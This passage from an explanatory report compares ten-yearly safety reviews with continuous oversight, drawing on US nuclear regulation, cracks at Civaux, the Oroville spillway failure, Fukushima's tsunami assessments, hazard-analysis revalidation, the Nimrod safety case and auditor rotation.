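Gradual change provides no such occasion, though the NRC has sometimes acted without one. In 1989 it asked operators to check motor-operated valves because laboratory tests had suggested that the valves might face loads nobody had allowed for. From 1988 it also made every operator search its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. This resembled a periodic review, but the agency did not require operators to repeat it regularly.

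### Whether continuous oversight does the same work

The NRC's claim to match periodic reviews rests largely on how much it inspects. In 2010, two or three resident inspectors worked full-time at each plant, and together with visiting specialists they inspected it for 6,000 to 10,000 hours a year. Every three years, a team also checked selected components against the original design and later modifications. The NRC spent about 20,000 hours on these design inspections at 24 sites in 2009. It also assessed every plant's performance each year. The NRC wrote that this effort gave it confidence in a level of safety comparable to that of a periodic review.

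Hours of inspection measure effort, but inspectors could spend thousands of them on individual items without seeing how those items add up. The NRC national report describes a more relevant procedure, in which inspectors look for combinations of problems that matter together even if none matters much alone. Its purpose is similar to that of a global assessment, although the inspectors work from problems that the operator or the NRC has already recorded.

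The national report also describes a case in which American oversight dealt with slow drift. Plants had limits on how many hours their staff could work, but managers could grant waivers, and these exceptions had become normal practice. In 1999, the number granted during shutdowns for refuelling or maintenance ranged from 7 at one site to 7,553 at another, and about a quarter of sites exceeded 2,000. NRC staff reported these figures in 2001, and the agency adopted enforceable limits in 2008. In 2010, sites averaged 38 waivers for the whole year. The regulator noticed the pattern by counting waivers across the industry, which a review of one plant could not have done. But the rule came nine years after the 1999 waivers, so a ten-yearly review would hardly have been slower.

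For the 2010 paper, NRC staff compared their own programmes with the IAEA's 14 safety factors and the global assessment. They found no significant gaps, but they did record some differences:

| Subject of a periodic review | American practice in 2010 |
|---|---|
| Plant design | The NRC had not historically reviewed international standards and practices |
| Estimates of accident risk | All plants had them, but no rule required operators to have them or keep them up to date |
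| Organisation | The NRC reviewed performance and administration, but not organisation itself |
| Global assessment | Annual performance assessments, with no ten-yearly judgment of the whole plant |

The NRC argued that any organisational weakness leading to worse performance would show up in inspection findings or performance indicators, which amounts to relying on an event trigger. But at Koeberg, only the global assessment revealed the culture of tolerating old deficiencies, and the assessors judged the plant safe to operate.

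The IAEA accepts alternatives to periodic reviews on certain conditions. According to its draft, a programme of routine, comprehensive assessments can achieve the same outcomes if its scope, frequency, depth and rigour are appropriate. Such a programme can also spread improvements over time, which spares the operator a large batch of work every ten years. But it should meet the same objectives as a periodic review, including determining how far the plant conforms to current standards. The IAEA also warns in the draft that routine and special reviews are generally not comprehensive enough to meet its requirement for systematic reassessment.

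The 20 experts who visited the NRC in 2010 nevertheless concluded that American licence renewal and oversight sufficiently met the objectives. They suggested that the agency use the findings from other countries' periodic reviews.

### The Argonne comparison

Before the visit, NRC staff had looked at five foreign reports and concluded that every finding lay in an area that American regulators also paid attention to. Afterwards, the agency commissioned a closer study from Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre. In *Evaluation and Analysis of A Few International Periodic Safety Review Summary Reports*, Chopra, Diercks and colleagues (2013) examined 14 documents from Finland, France, Slovenia, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Taiwan and Britain. The three French documents covered 34 reactors of similar design.

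American engineers already knew about many of the problems described in these documents, including corrosion cracks in nickel alloy parts, steam generators that needed replacing, vibration after plants raised their power output, and debris that could block the strainers through which emergency cooling water recirculates. Some overlap was likely because most of the nine countries based their rules at least partly on American codes and guidance.

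Other problems were not commonly reported at US plants. At Olkiluoto in Finland, a valve on a steam line failed because the permanent magnet that held it open had weakened over time. Some seals in the same plant's emergency diesel generators had become brittle, and further deterioration could have prevented several generators from starting. Having more than one generator lets a plant survive the loss of one, but it offers little protection if the same part ages at the same rate in all of them. At Kori in South Korea, the operator needed a long-term plan for monitoring radiation damage to protective coatings inside the containment building, because loose coating could clog the strainers after a severe accident. At Sizewell B in Britain, the operator had no plans to inspect hard-to-reach parts of the electrical earthing system until the regulator required it to.

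The study gave the NRC a useful list of things to check, but it is weak evidence about which system works better. If a problem is missing from American reports, US plants may not have it, or nobody may have looked for it. The examples also don't prove that periodic reviews discovered the deterioration. The valve at Olkiluoto failed, so its operator would probably have learned about the magnet without a review. Sizewell B is a better example of the regulator's assessment adding something, but the assessment identified a gap in inspection, and the earthing system may have been in good condition.

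Chopra and colleagues also had limited material. They worked from regulators' assessments, almost all in translation, which varied too much in content to be comparable and seldom explained how serious a problem was. They concentrated on the six safety factors closest to ageing and on operating experience. Their comparison is therefore little help in judging hazards, organisation or the global assessment, and American practice differs most from a periodic review in the last two. A direct test would require full periodic reviews at several US plants and a check of which findings were new to the inspectors.

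In April 2015, after the pilot study and a further evaluation, NRC staff concluded that American oversight would be sufficient to detect and correct the problems described in the foreign reports if they occurred at US plants, and saw no need to change the system. They were judging what inspectors would find, and the national report gives no figures for how often inspectors have found such problems.

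### The American position in 2026

The NRC repeats in its 2026 national report that its oversight achieves safety comparable to that of periodic reviews, and it considers its licence renewal process an equally acceptable basis for long-term operation. As of 2025, 97 US reactors had received a first renewal, and 13 of the 94 reactors in operation had received a second, which allows operation beyond 60 years. The rules set no limit on the number of renewals.

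NRC staff completed the text of that report in August 2025, and the agency has since begun to change the system the report describes. It has proposed expiry dates for some of its obsolete rules in response to a presidential order on energy regulations, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a much broader revision of its licensing and oversight rules. Licence renewals would last 40 years instead of 20, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The NRC justifies the longer term on the grounds that most US reactors are already operating beyond 40 years and following approved programmes for managing ageing.

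The same proposal would give operators more freedom to modify their plants. They could use numerical risk estimates to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in risk. They could also alter some methods of safety analysis without NRC review if they had an acceptable programme for validating the new ones. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) lists the reactor oversight programme, whose day-to-day checks are supposed to catch accumulated changes, among those the agency has recently overhauled.

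If the NRC adopts the proposal, the time between renewal reviews could double while operators gain more discretion over the changes they make in between. The NRC would then have to rely more on continuous oversight to detect drift. The international experts judged the American system an adequate substitute in 2010, under shorter renewals and tighter rules on changes, so their judgment would not automatically apply to the new arrangements.

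## How deep a review must look: deterioration found and missed

Under both ten-yearly reviews and continuous oversight, people find only the deterioration that their methods can reveal. A reviewer can read the previous report, walk round the site, test a sample of the equipment, or recheck the drawings and measurements behind the original approval. In 2021, scheduled tests at a French reactor revealed cracks in pipes that engineers had thought resistant to cracking. At Oroville Dam in California, almost 50 years of inspections and reviews missed the weaknesses that wrecked a spillway in 2017. Before the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japanese operators' periodic reviews did not reassess the danger from tsunamis.

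### Unexpected cracks at Civaux 1

EDF, the state-controlled company that runs France's nuclear plants, shuts each reactor for major inspections every ten years, in step with its periodic safety review. In autumn 2021, technicians at Civaux 1 used ultrasound to test welds in the safety injection pipes. If the main cooling circuit breaks, these pipes carry water containing boron into the reactor to cool the fuel and suppress the nuclear reaction. A crack returns an echo, but a harmless feature of the weld can too, so technicians have to decide which they have found.

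The inspectors were looking for thermal fatigue, which is cracking caused by repeated temperature changes. EDF reported some echoes to ASN, then the French nuclear regulator, on 21 October, and sent sections of pipe to a laboratory. In December it told ASN that the cause was stress corrosion, in which cracks grow through metal that is under tension and in contact with a corrosive fluid. Engineers had considered the stainless steel in these pipes resistant to it. *Stress Corrosion Cracking in French Reactors* (Simon, 2024), by ASN's head of pressure vessels, describes the discovery as accidental, as does *La maintenance du parc électronucléaire d'EDF en France*, by the Cour des comptes, the French national audit office.

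The ultrasonic method was better suited to detecting thermal fatigue than stress corrosion. ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2, Chooz B2* (2022) explains that technicians may therefore have classified echoes from real cracks as spurious. They had recorded such "spurious" echoes during earlier ten-yearly outages at both Chooz reactors, which share Civaux's design. EDF shut the two reactors and retested them with an improved method. Early results at Chooz B2 resembled those at Civaux, and laboratory work later confirmed stress corrosion at the other Chooz reactor, according to EDF's *update nuclear on may 18th 2022* (2022). The earlier inspections at Chooz had taken place on schedule and picked up signals, but the reactors went back into service because nobody examined the metal.

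Civaux 1 also had a ten-yearly outage in 2011, and inspectors found no defect in these pipes, according to EDF (2022). The pipes may have been sound at the time. The Cour des comptes notes that stress corrosion can take decades to start a crack, which then grows by up to a millimetre a year. The first cracks found in 2021 were between 1 and 6 millimetres deep, so they could all have started after 2011. But the dismissed echoes at Chooz show that a clean result from this test did not prove the metal was sound.

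The discovery then triggered early checks on other reactors in the fleet. EDF shut Civaux 2 in November 2021, ahead of the reactor's ten-yearly outage. ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon* (2022) reports that EDF also searched old test results for echoes that technicians had dismissed, and used them to pick six more reactors for early inspection. In all, EDF shut down about 15 reactors or kept them shut for longer. The two most susceptible designs accounted for 16 of its 56 reactors.

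By February 2024, EDF had carried out 972 weld inspections and found 54 cracks more than 2 millimetres deep. Most were less than 6 millimetres deep, in pipe walls 20 to 25 millimetres thick, but according to Simon, a crack could threaten the pipe at a depth of around 5 to 7 millimetres. The deepest crack, at Penly 1, measured 23 millimetres and was in a weld that the builders had ground out and redone during construction.

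French nuclear output fell to 279 terawatt-hours in 2022, about a quarter below its 2016–2019 average. EDF attributes a loss of roughly 90 terawatt-hours to stress corrosion alone, and estimates that this reduced its operating earnings by €34.4 billion between 2021 and 2024. The Cour des comptes puts the figure at €38.4 billion, and counts another €1.28 billion for inspections and repairs. These sums depend heavily on the exceptionally high electricity prices of 2022, so they are a poor guide to how dangerous the cracks were. They also reflect how similar French reactors are. ASNR, which replaced ASN in 2025, warns that a flaw in a standardised design could affect every reactor that shares it.

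Civaux is good evidence for reviewing on a fixed date. The cracks had not gone through the pipe wall, so no leak alerted the operators, and without the scheduled tests the cracks could have kept growing. Civaux is weaker evidence that the inspection programme was well designed. Technicians tested the weld only because it was on the list of welds to check for thermal fatigue, and Simon adds that standard ten-yearly programmes cover parts of the neighbouring pipework poorly.

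The cracks count as drift because they grew while the reactor was in service, although some of the conditions for them had existed from the start. Investigators consider the layout of the pipes the main factor and old weld repairs a lesser one, and they do not think age alone explains the cracking. Better ultrasound now also reveals tiny imperfections that may have been in the steel since construction, so inspectors may find more flaws only because their instruments have improved. A working group of Western European regulators has recommended measuring some welds before a new reactor starts up, which would give later inspectors a baseline.

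### Flaws that date from manufacture

In 2012, ultrasonic inspections at two Belgian reactors, Doel 3 and Tihange 2, revealed thousands of small flaws inside the steel walls of the reactor vessels. As at Civaux, the inspectors had been looking for something else, in this case cracks just beneath the vessels' inner lining. The accepted explanation is that hydrogen trapped in the steel during forging in the 1970s caused the flaws.

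The vessels contained the flaws before they entered service, so a latent defect of this kind is not drift. The original approval was mistaken because the people who gave it did not know the steel was flawed.

Reviewers have to come back to catch drift, because a pipe that is sound today may crack later. One sufficiently thorough examination can settle whether a part left the factory with a defect, but a superficial examination will never settle it, even if repeated every ten years. The two problems overlap if a manufacturing flaw starts to grow, so engineers in Belgium had to consider both whether the vessels were strong enough with their flaws and whether the flaws were growing.

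In a similar case in France, EDF learned in late 2014 that some steel forgings for Flamanville 3, a reactor still under construction, contained zones with too much carbon, which can make steel more brittle. This discovery, rather than scheduled reviews of the older reactors, prompted a search of the operating fleet, which found the problem in 46 steam generators at 18 reactors. The Cour des comptes reports that further tests and calculations allowed all 18 to keep running.

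### How cracks at Oroville became normal

Oroville is the tallest dam in the United States. The California Department of Water Resources owns it, and its regulators are a state dam safety division and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses hydropower dams. Surplus water normally passes through gates and down the service spillway, a long concrete chute. If the lake rises too high, water also flows over a separate concrete crest, the emergency spillway, and down an unprotected hillside.

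On 7 February 2017, water flowing down the chute got through cracks and joints in the concrete slab and lifted part of it. The flow then eroded the weak rock underneath. Managers restricted use of the damaged chute while the lake was rising, and water went over the emergency spillway for the first time in the dam's history. The overflow was only 1.6 feet deep, but it eroded the hillside so fast that the authorities ordered about 180,000 people to leave.

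Two groups of specialists investigated the Oroville spillway incident. The Independent Forensic Team (2018) looked at the whole history of the spillways. A panel set up by FERC concentrated on federal oversight and reported in *Assessment of Oroville Spillway Incident Causes* (Hendron, Pinto and colleagues, 2018).

The chute's design called for a slab at least 15 inches thick, but drainpipes underneath protruded into the concrete and left 7 inches or less above them. Cracks appeared along the drains within a month of construction. When the spillway first operated, in 1969, large amounts of water poured from drains intended for groundwater. Observers found this "mystifying" and attributed it to leaks through the slab, but the department took no significant action. Inspectors recorded the cracks and flows for decades with little or no concern, much as NASA's engineers came to accept damaged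 O-rings.

The department repaired the chute in 1977, 1985, 1997, 2009 and 2013. Some patches failed within a few years, and new areas of concrete deteriorated. That pattern suggested widespread damage, but the department classed the later repairs as routine maintenance and did not submit them to its regulators. In 2014, a review team looked at the chute and concluded it was in good condition. According to the Independent Forensic Team, the reviewers may have mistaken year-old patches for 2009 repairs that were holding up well.

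More frequent inspections would probably not have helped. Inspectors often viewed the chute from a deck at the top, where they could see only its upper, flatter part. Even if they had inspected the steep section, they would have found the cracks and crumbling concrete that everyone already knew about.

The dam also had a more substantial review about every five years. Independent consultants gathered a great deal of information and completed eight federal reports in nearly 45 years. They tended to concentrate on what had changed since the previous review, and the forensic team found passages copied from one report to the next. The chute looked fine by that standard because its cracks and wet drains had already been there at the previous review.

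In 2014 the reviewers came close to identifying the danger. They asked whether erosion could reach the gates and release the lake if the chute slab failed. They decided it could not, which may well have been correct, and took the scenario no further. Their method focused on failures that would release the lake, so they did not pursue one that could destroy the spillway and leave operators without enough ways to lower the water level.

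### The rock that "will not erode"

The 2014 team also relied on a false description of the rock. The original geologists had described the site correctly, and the error entered later.

| Date | Evidence in the records | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Boreholes showed weathered rock tens of feet deep in places | Geologists warned that it would erode faster and needed protection in critical places |
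| Final geological report | The report omitted the detailed borehole logs | Its opening description, read alone, suggested hard, dense rock |
| 2005 | Logs attached to a department memorandum showed deep weathering | The memorandum described bedrock "that will not erode" |
| 2009 | A table listed weathered material down to 36.5 feet | The department's study assumed 3 to 4 feet of erodible material |
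| 2014 | The team did not check the geological records carefully | It ruled out serious erosion below the emergency spillway |

The 2005 memorandum was a reply to outside groups, which had used the original records to question the safety of the emergency spillway while the dam's federal licence was up for renewal. FERC asked the department to investigate. The department reviewed the question only very briefly, and FERC apparently did not notice that the attached logs contradicted the conclusion. The event trigger worked as intended, in that someone raised the right question and the department had to answer it, but the answer was wrong because neither the department nor FERC compared it with the evidence.

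The service spillway had a similar history. The builders' 1970 geological map shows a broad zone of badly weathered rock where the chute later broke. The specification required workers to dig out such material and replace it with concrete, but they left much of it in place and set the slab's steel anchors in it. Later reviewers nevertheless described the foundation as competent or excellent rock.

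Oroville therefore had both latent defects and drift. The thin slab and poor foundation dated from construction, while the concrete weakened and its steel corroded over the following decades. The investigators disagree about part of the mechanism. Hendron and colleagues think that leaking water slowly washed soil from beneath the slab until a section settled, and the fast-flowing water then caught its edge. The forensic team thought it more likely that water pressure lifted the slab directly. On either account, reviewers could have recognised the danger by connecting the leaking cracks with the material under the chute.

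### What the investigators wanted, and the rules of 2021

The Independent Forensic Team found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed the chute's design, construction and performance together in detail. It recommended periodic reviews that start from complete original records and do not rely mainly on earlier findings. For each part of a dam, reviewers should ask whether it matches current practice and, if not, whether the difference creates a risk of failure. If they lack the information to decide, they should consider whether the possible danger justifies further investigation.

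Original records were essential at Oroville because the later evidence was ambiguous. A crack in a thick slab on sound rock may need only a patch, but the same crack in a thin slab above a drain and weak rock can let in water that lifts the concrete. The two cases look the same from the surface, so an inspector needs the construction drawings and geological map to tell them apart.

Hendron and colleagues reached similar conclusions about the federal process. They described parts of the five-yearly reports as "merely updates" and concluded that some consultants had not read the original geology reports. One review had to cover several large dams and other structures, which encouraged a cursory reading. The panel also thought the department had mistaken compliance with its regulators' instructions for safety. Its proposals included comparing each structure as built with its design, sending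 repair plans to FERC before work started, and having a standing board of experts re-examine 5 to 10 completed reviews a year.

The panel gave the 2014 review some credit because consultants had finally asked for the missing stability calculations for the two spillways' concrete structures. But the department proposed to update its earthquake studies first, FERC agreed, and the results were not available when the emergency came in 2017.

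FERC revised its dam safety rules in December 2021. Independent consultants still report every five years, but they now alternate between two levels of review. A periodic inspection concentrates on the dam's condition and recent performance. A comprehensive assessment, which each dam should receive every ten years, also covers the original design, construction and supporting calculations, and includes a new analysis of how the dam could fail and the risks involved. The periodic inspection is close to an update of the previous review, while the comprehensive assessment is meant to start again from the original evidence.

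This addresses the main fault in the old system, since consultants can no longer treat every review as a list of recent changes. But they may still read the records uncritically. The people who misjudged the rock in 2005 and 2009 had borehole data in their own documents. With a ten-year cycle, some dams may not have their first comprehensive assessment until the early 2030s.

### Fukushima's periodic reviews

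Japanese operators began periodic safety reviews voluntarily in 1992, and the government made them compulsory in 2003. According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), these reviews did not re-examine a plant's design or reassess external hazards in light of new information. Japan's government had said in 2010 that the reviews covered the operator's safety activities, and that the plants' designs already had sufficient margins.

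Making the reviews compulsory reduced outside scrutiny in one respect. Officials had previously received and examined the reports, but after 2003 operators no longer had to submit them, and inspectors only checked that each operator had carried out its review adequately.

A separate assessment of ageing was due after 30 years of operation and every ten years after that. On 7 February 2011, the regulator approved the 40-year assessment of Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi and allowed the reactor to run for another decade. The tsunami struck 32 days later. The assessment was meant to examine the condition of components, and the plant's defences against the sea were outside its scope, so the timing does not imply that it was careless.

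The plant's owner, TEPCO, recalculated the tsunami hazard several times, but outside the periodic reviews. Heights in the table are in metres above the plant's reference sea level. The main buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above that level.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | A Chilean tsunami's height at a nearby port in 1960 | 3.1 | Used it for the licence |
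| 2002 | A new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 | Raised pumps or their motors |
| 2008 | A trial that assumed a large earthquake off Fukushima | Up to 15.7 | Sought further study |
| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 | Raised pumps or their motors |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | 13.1, with flooding up to 15.5 | |

The licence still rested on the 1966 figure when the tsunami came. TEPCO never formally submitted its later results, and the regulator knew of them but did not review them. In 2006 the regulator had asked operators to check their plants against new earthquake guidelines, a task that included tsunamis. By the end of 2010 it had received reports on three of the six Fukushima Daiichi units. None contained the tsunami evaluation, because that was planned for completion by 2016.

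The IAEA argues that a fuller periodic review would have given the operator and the regulator a formal occasion to reconsider the hazard. The agency is judging Japan against the IAEA's own guidance, but its argument is sound within limits. A compulsory chapter on external hazards would have required someone to give the regulator a figure and defend it.

A review that calculated the tsunami height might still have reached the wrong figure. The accepted Japanese standard was the civil engineers' method, which assumed that no large earthquake would start off the coast of Fukushima because the historical records contained none. Reviewers who applied it properly would have arrived at about 6 metres and approved the raised pumps. International practice allowed for earthquakes larger and closer than any on record, and used evidence from similar geological zones elsewhere. The IAEA concludes that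 either precaution would have produced a height close to TEPCO's trial result. To catch the problem, a review needed to include tsunamis and question the national standard for calculating them.

Scientific understanding of the tsunami hazard at Fukushima advanced, but the plant's licence stayed the same. This was not missed deterioration in the strict sense, because the plant's elevation had not dropped and the hazard was as great in 1966 as in 2011. Japan's new regulator has since required operators to evaluate safety comprehensively, including conformity with current rules, and to submit the results.

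### Why some reviews found the problem

In each case, somebody already had a sign of trouble. Technicians at Civaux and Chooz had ultrasonic echoes, Oroville's owner had borehole logs and drains full of water, and TEPCO had a calculated tsunami height of 15.7 metres. Civaux differed crucially because EDF cut out the pipe and had a laboratory examine it, a test that could disprove the accepted view of the steel. Oroville's reviewers mostly checked whether familiar conditions had changed, and Japan's periodic reviews excluded the relevant question.

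The evidence a review examines matters more than the amount of work put into it. The five-yearly reviews at Oroville took considerable effort and money, but spending more hours comparing each report with the last would have added little. A few days studying the construction photographs and the 1970 geological map might have been enough to justify drilling through the slab.

Pipe operators and dam owners cannot cut or drill everywhere. EDF's later inspection programme is a reasonable compromise. It tests a larger share of welds on the pipes that engineers think susceptible to stress corrosion, and a smaller share on pipes they think safe. If cracks turn up in the smaller sample, the engineers learn that their theory is wrong, which they could not learn by testing only the suspect pipes. At Oroville, the equivalent would have been to test the rock in a few places even though everyone believed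 it was sound.

Deeper investigation is useful only if someone must act on the result. TEPCO tested the accepted assumption about earthquakes and calculated a flood height close to the one that later occurred. It then asked for more study without protecting the plant in the meantime. A review can avoid this by setting a date for a decision and requiring temporary precautions if the evidence is still in dispute.

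These cases cannot show how often scheduled reviews succeed, because failures are investigated far more than successes. The forensic report on Oroville is 584 pages long, and about 180 experts from 42 countries contributed to the IAEA's work on Fukushima. But when a consultant notices a blocked drain and the owner clears it, the only record may be a line in a maintenance file. The success at Civaux is well documented largely because it was so expensive.

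Suppose 100 dams have a hidden weakness and reviewers find it at 90 of them. The owners repair those 90, and one of the other ten fails. The public record will then contain a long account of one missed warning, almost nothing about the 90 weaknesses that reviewers caught, and little about the nine they missed at dams that didn't fail. Investigators of a failure also face the problem of hindsight, as the Independent Forensic Team acknowledges, because they know which of many old documents turned out to matter.

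Better evidence would cover everything that reviewers examined, including what was sound. The French figure of 54 cracks in 972 weld inspections comes closer, but EDF concentrated on suspect pipes, so the rate elsewhere is probably lower. After the Oroville failure, regulators told other dam owners to review their concrete spillway chutes. Counting how many of those chutes had serious weaknesses that earlier reviews had missed would be better evidence about those reviews than another study of Oroville.

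## Who reviews, and how reviews become routine

Reviewing can itself become routine, as reviewers are often short of time and have the previous report in front of them. At Oroville, five-yearly reports repeated passages from earlier ones. Reviews can therefore drift much as the systems they examine do. Reviewers may adopt the last team's assumptions, expect to find the system safe, or depend on the organisation that runs it. Staff may also work differently while somebody is watching.

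### Updating or redoing a hazard analysis

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals to carry out a process hazard analysis and revalidate it every five years. In the most common method, a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team of engineers and operators divides the process into sections and asks what would happen in each if, for example, the flow stopped or a vessel overfilled. They record the causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards, then judge the risk and recommend improvements.

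Perry and Myers (2013), in *Streamline Your Process Hazard Analysis*, write that a team can revalidate an analysis by redoing it from scratch or by updating the old one to reflect modifications, incidents and new information. An update takes about a tenth as long as the original study, according to the consultancy Process Improvement Institute (2019).

An update can account for a new pump or a recent near miss, but it is much less likely to reveal a hazard the first team overlooked or a safeguard that never worked, because neither has changed. A conference paper, *The Most Effective Approach to Updating PHAs* (2020), warns that these sessions can become "a mind-numbing exercise in blind agreement" with the previous analysis. It also describes pressure to finish quickly and a mistaken belief that a good update can repair a bad original.

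In April 2010, a heat exchanger ruptured at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, killing seven workers. Hydrogen had entered the hot steel and cracked it, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger* (2014). Successive hazard analyses, including those by the previous owner, Shell, had listed safeguards based on judgment without checking that they worked, the trade publication Inspectioneering reported (2014). Data on the actual operating conditions was not readily available. A reviewer who only updated such an analysis could easily have found it in order. Redoing the analysis might also have missed the danger, because the board's modelling showed that some of the damage had occurred under conditions rated safe on the industry's standard chart.

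In 2013, a reboiler, a heat exchanger that boils the liquid in a distillation column, ruptured at a plant in Geismar, Louisiana. Two people died and 167 reported injuries, according to the CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016). The reboiler was on standby, behind closed valves that cut it off from its pressure relief device. According to a summary by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), the hazard analysis team had assumed both of the plant's reboilers were running because the drawings did not show the valves. A 2006 analysis had recommended a safeguard for the reboiler, but the company did not implement it properly. To catch such errors, reviewers have to inspect the pipework itself, even if the drawings are tidy and the action list is complete.

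The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-supported body, advises on choosing between the two approaches in *Guidelines for Revalidating a Process Hazard Analysis* (2023). The choice depends mainly on whether the requirements have changed significantly, whether the previous analysis was deficient, and whether there have been too many modifications or serious surprises in operation. It also depends on how long ago the analysis was last redone. A team can redo some sections and update the rest.

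Perry and Myers favour continuous revalidation, in which one person amends the file after every modification or incident. At the five-year meeting, the team only has to confirm that the information is correct. Continuous revalidation keeps the file current and probably improves the assessment of each modification, because the engineer has to consult the existing analysis. But the five-year meeting is the only one at which a whole team might question the file, and this approach reduces it to checking that the file is up to date.

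They also suggest starting from a finished analysis when analyzing a similar process at another plant, which can save up to half the time. The second team must check that every safeguard in the worksheets exists at its own site. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Effective revalidation of risk assessments* (2024) is stricter about copying. It notes that "identical" units diverge once people start operating them, and rejects the assumption that an analysis of one can simply be copied to another.

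### What an update found at Fawley

ExxonMobil had repeated the hazard studies at its Fawley refinery and chemical complex, in southern England, several times, and each round found fewer significant risks. Kenny (2019), in *HAZOP Revalidation and Focus on Major Accident Hazards*, says this is because earlier rounds had dealt with the worst problems. That is plausible, but the number of findings would also fall if teams using the same method kept missing the same hazards.

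In 2018 Fawley tried a "Delta HAZOP", which covers only what has changed since the last full study. The team uses the list of approved modifications and also searches operating data for changes that nobody recorded as changes.

On one unit, this search led to a high-level alarm on a tower whose safety valves release to the open air. In 2005, a similar tower at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled during a restart and caused an explosion. An earlier assessment at Fawley had rated the risk as low. Since then, the worst alarm had gone off 14 times, a sharp increase. Problems with the steam supply were shutting the unit down two or three times a year, and every restart risked overfilling the tower. The alarm was also positioned so low that operators might get used to it, and the site had gone from testing it several times a year to once every three or four years.

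The team concluded that the extra restarts had made the dangerous situation about ten times as frequent, and it raised the risk rating to medium for this tower and seven others like it. The previous study had identified the hazard correctly, but its assumption about how often the unit would restart had gone out of date. The reviewers found this cumulative change after routine oversight had missed it.

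Kenny reports that Delta HAZOPs halve the meeting time, although they need more preparation. In the Chemical Processing podcast *Revalidating Process Hazard Analysis*, safety specialist Trish Kerin suggests that AI could help by sorting the data for trends. The Fawley reviews produced about half as many comments as a full study would have, but uncovered more significant risks. These results come from the company's own engineer and the first two reviews of this kind at the site, so they are encouraging but not conclusive.

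The main weakness of a Delta HAZOP, which Kenny acknowledges, is that it misses whatever the previous team missed, so he proposes alternating it with full studies. The IChemE Safety Centre, which developed the method into guidance for the whole industry, allows it only if the plant has had at least one good full study while in operation and no serious incident or near miss since. But the guidance doesn't limit the number of Delta HAZOPs in a row, as long as the operator confirms each time that the method is suitable. It also counts the "selective revision of an earlier study" as a redo, so in principle a plant could follow it for decades without anyone doing a new study from scratch.

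### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The British government commissioned Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) traced the danger to three stages of design. The original aircraft of about 1969 had a duct that carried very hot air between the engines. In about 1979, engineers connected a cooling system to the duct, which kept it hot for longer in flight. In about 1989, they fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment, so overflowing fuel could reach the duct.

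The Ministry of Defence had a chance to discover this combination before the accident. It had commissioned a safety case, a documented argument that the Nimrod was safe enough for its intended use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared it with the ministry's Nimrod team, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. No crash had prompted the safety case, and like a scheduled review, it made people examine an aircraft that seemed to be working well.

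Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", and did not tell the ministry how much work remained. The ministry's team did not check the reports carefully, and QinetiQ supported the work without reading them. The review's summary concludes that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. A careful reader could have seen before the accident that most of the hazards were unresolved, although the fatal one is easier to pick out in hindsight.

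Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believe this treat a safety case as a way to document a conclusion they have already reached. The flying record was some evidence of safety, but much of it predated the permanent refuelling equipment, so it was weaker evidence for the safety of the aircraft flown in 2006.

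In a 2013 speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, Haddon-Cave also said that the ministry had outsourced the work during a period of reorganisation and budget cuts. He proposed a shorter "risk case" as a replacement. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, it should be "home-grown", meaning that the organisation responsible for the equipment should write it. Its staff know the aircraft, but they may also be the people most convinced that it is safe. A separate adviser is a sensible safeguard, provided they read the documents and can refuse to approve them. QinetiQ was separate from BAE Systems but provided almost no scrutiny.

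### Whether changing the auditor helps

Auditors face a similar conflict, because the companies they audit also pay them. Many governments therefore make companies change auditors after a set number of years. Some require a new audit firm and others only a new lead partner within the same firm. Since 2016, the European Union has required both for listed companies, banks and insurers, with maximum terms of ten years for the firm and seven for the partner. The United States requires a new partner every five years but has never required a new firm.

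Supporters of auditor rotation expect a new auditor to notice what the previous one had stopped questioning, and to have less to lose by challenging the client. They also expect the outgoing auditor to work harder in the final year, because a successor will see the results. Opponents respond that valuable knowledge of the business leaves with the old auditor, and that the new one may miss serious errors while still learning. An auditor with a fixed end date also has less reason to acquire that knowledge.

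*A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) covers 128 studies published between 2000 and 2022. Of these, 43 favoured mandatory rotation, 41 found it harmful, 33 were neutral and 11 had mixed results. The 92 studies of audit quality were similarly split, with 32 positive, 29 negative, 22 neutral and 9 mixed.

A simple count gives weak studies as much weight as strong ones, and many of these studies had no data on compulsory rotation. Of the 80 that dealt only with changes of audit firm, 52 covered countries that had never required such changes. The American studies mostly compared companies that had kept an auditor for a long time with companies that had not. But a company that changes its auditor voluntarily may have quarrelled with the old one or be in financial trouble, so its accounts are a poor guide to the effects of a legal requirement.

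Evidence from countries that tried firm rotation is more favourable, though not uniformly. Studies of company accounts in Italy, Brazil, Nigeria and Turkey found that audit quality improved or stayed the same. One of the Italian studies found an improvement only among clients of firms outside the Big Four, the largest international networks. In Indonesia and South Korea, quality fell under compulsory firm rotation and improved after the governments abolished it. Florio concludes that no single rule suits every country.

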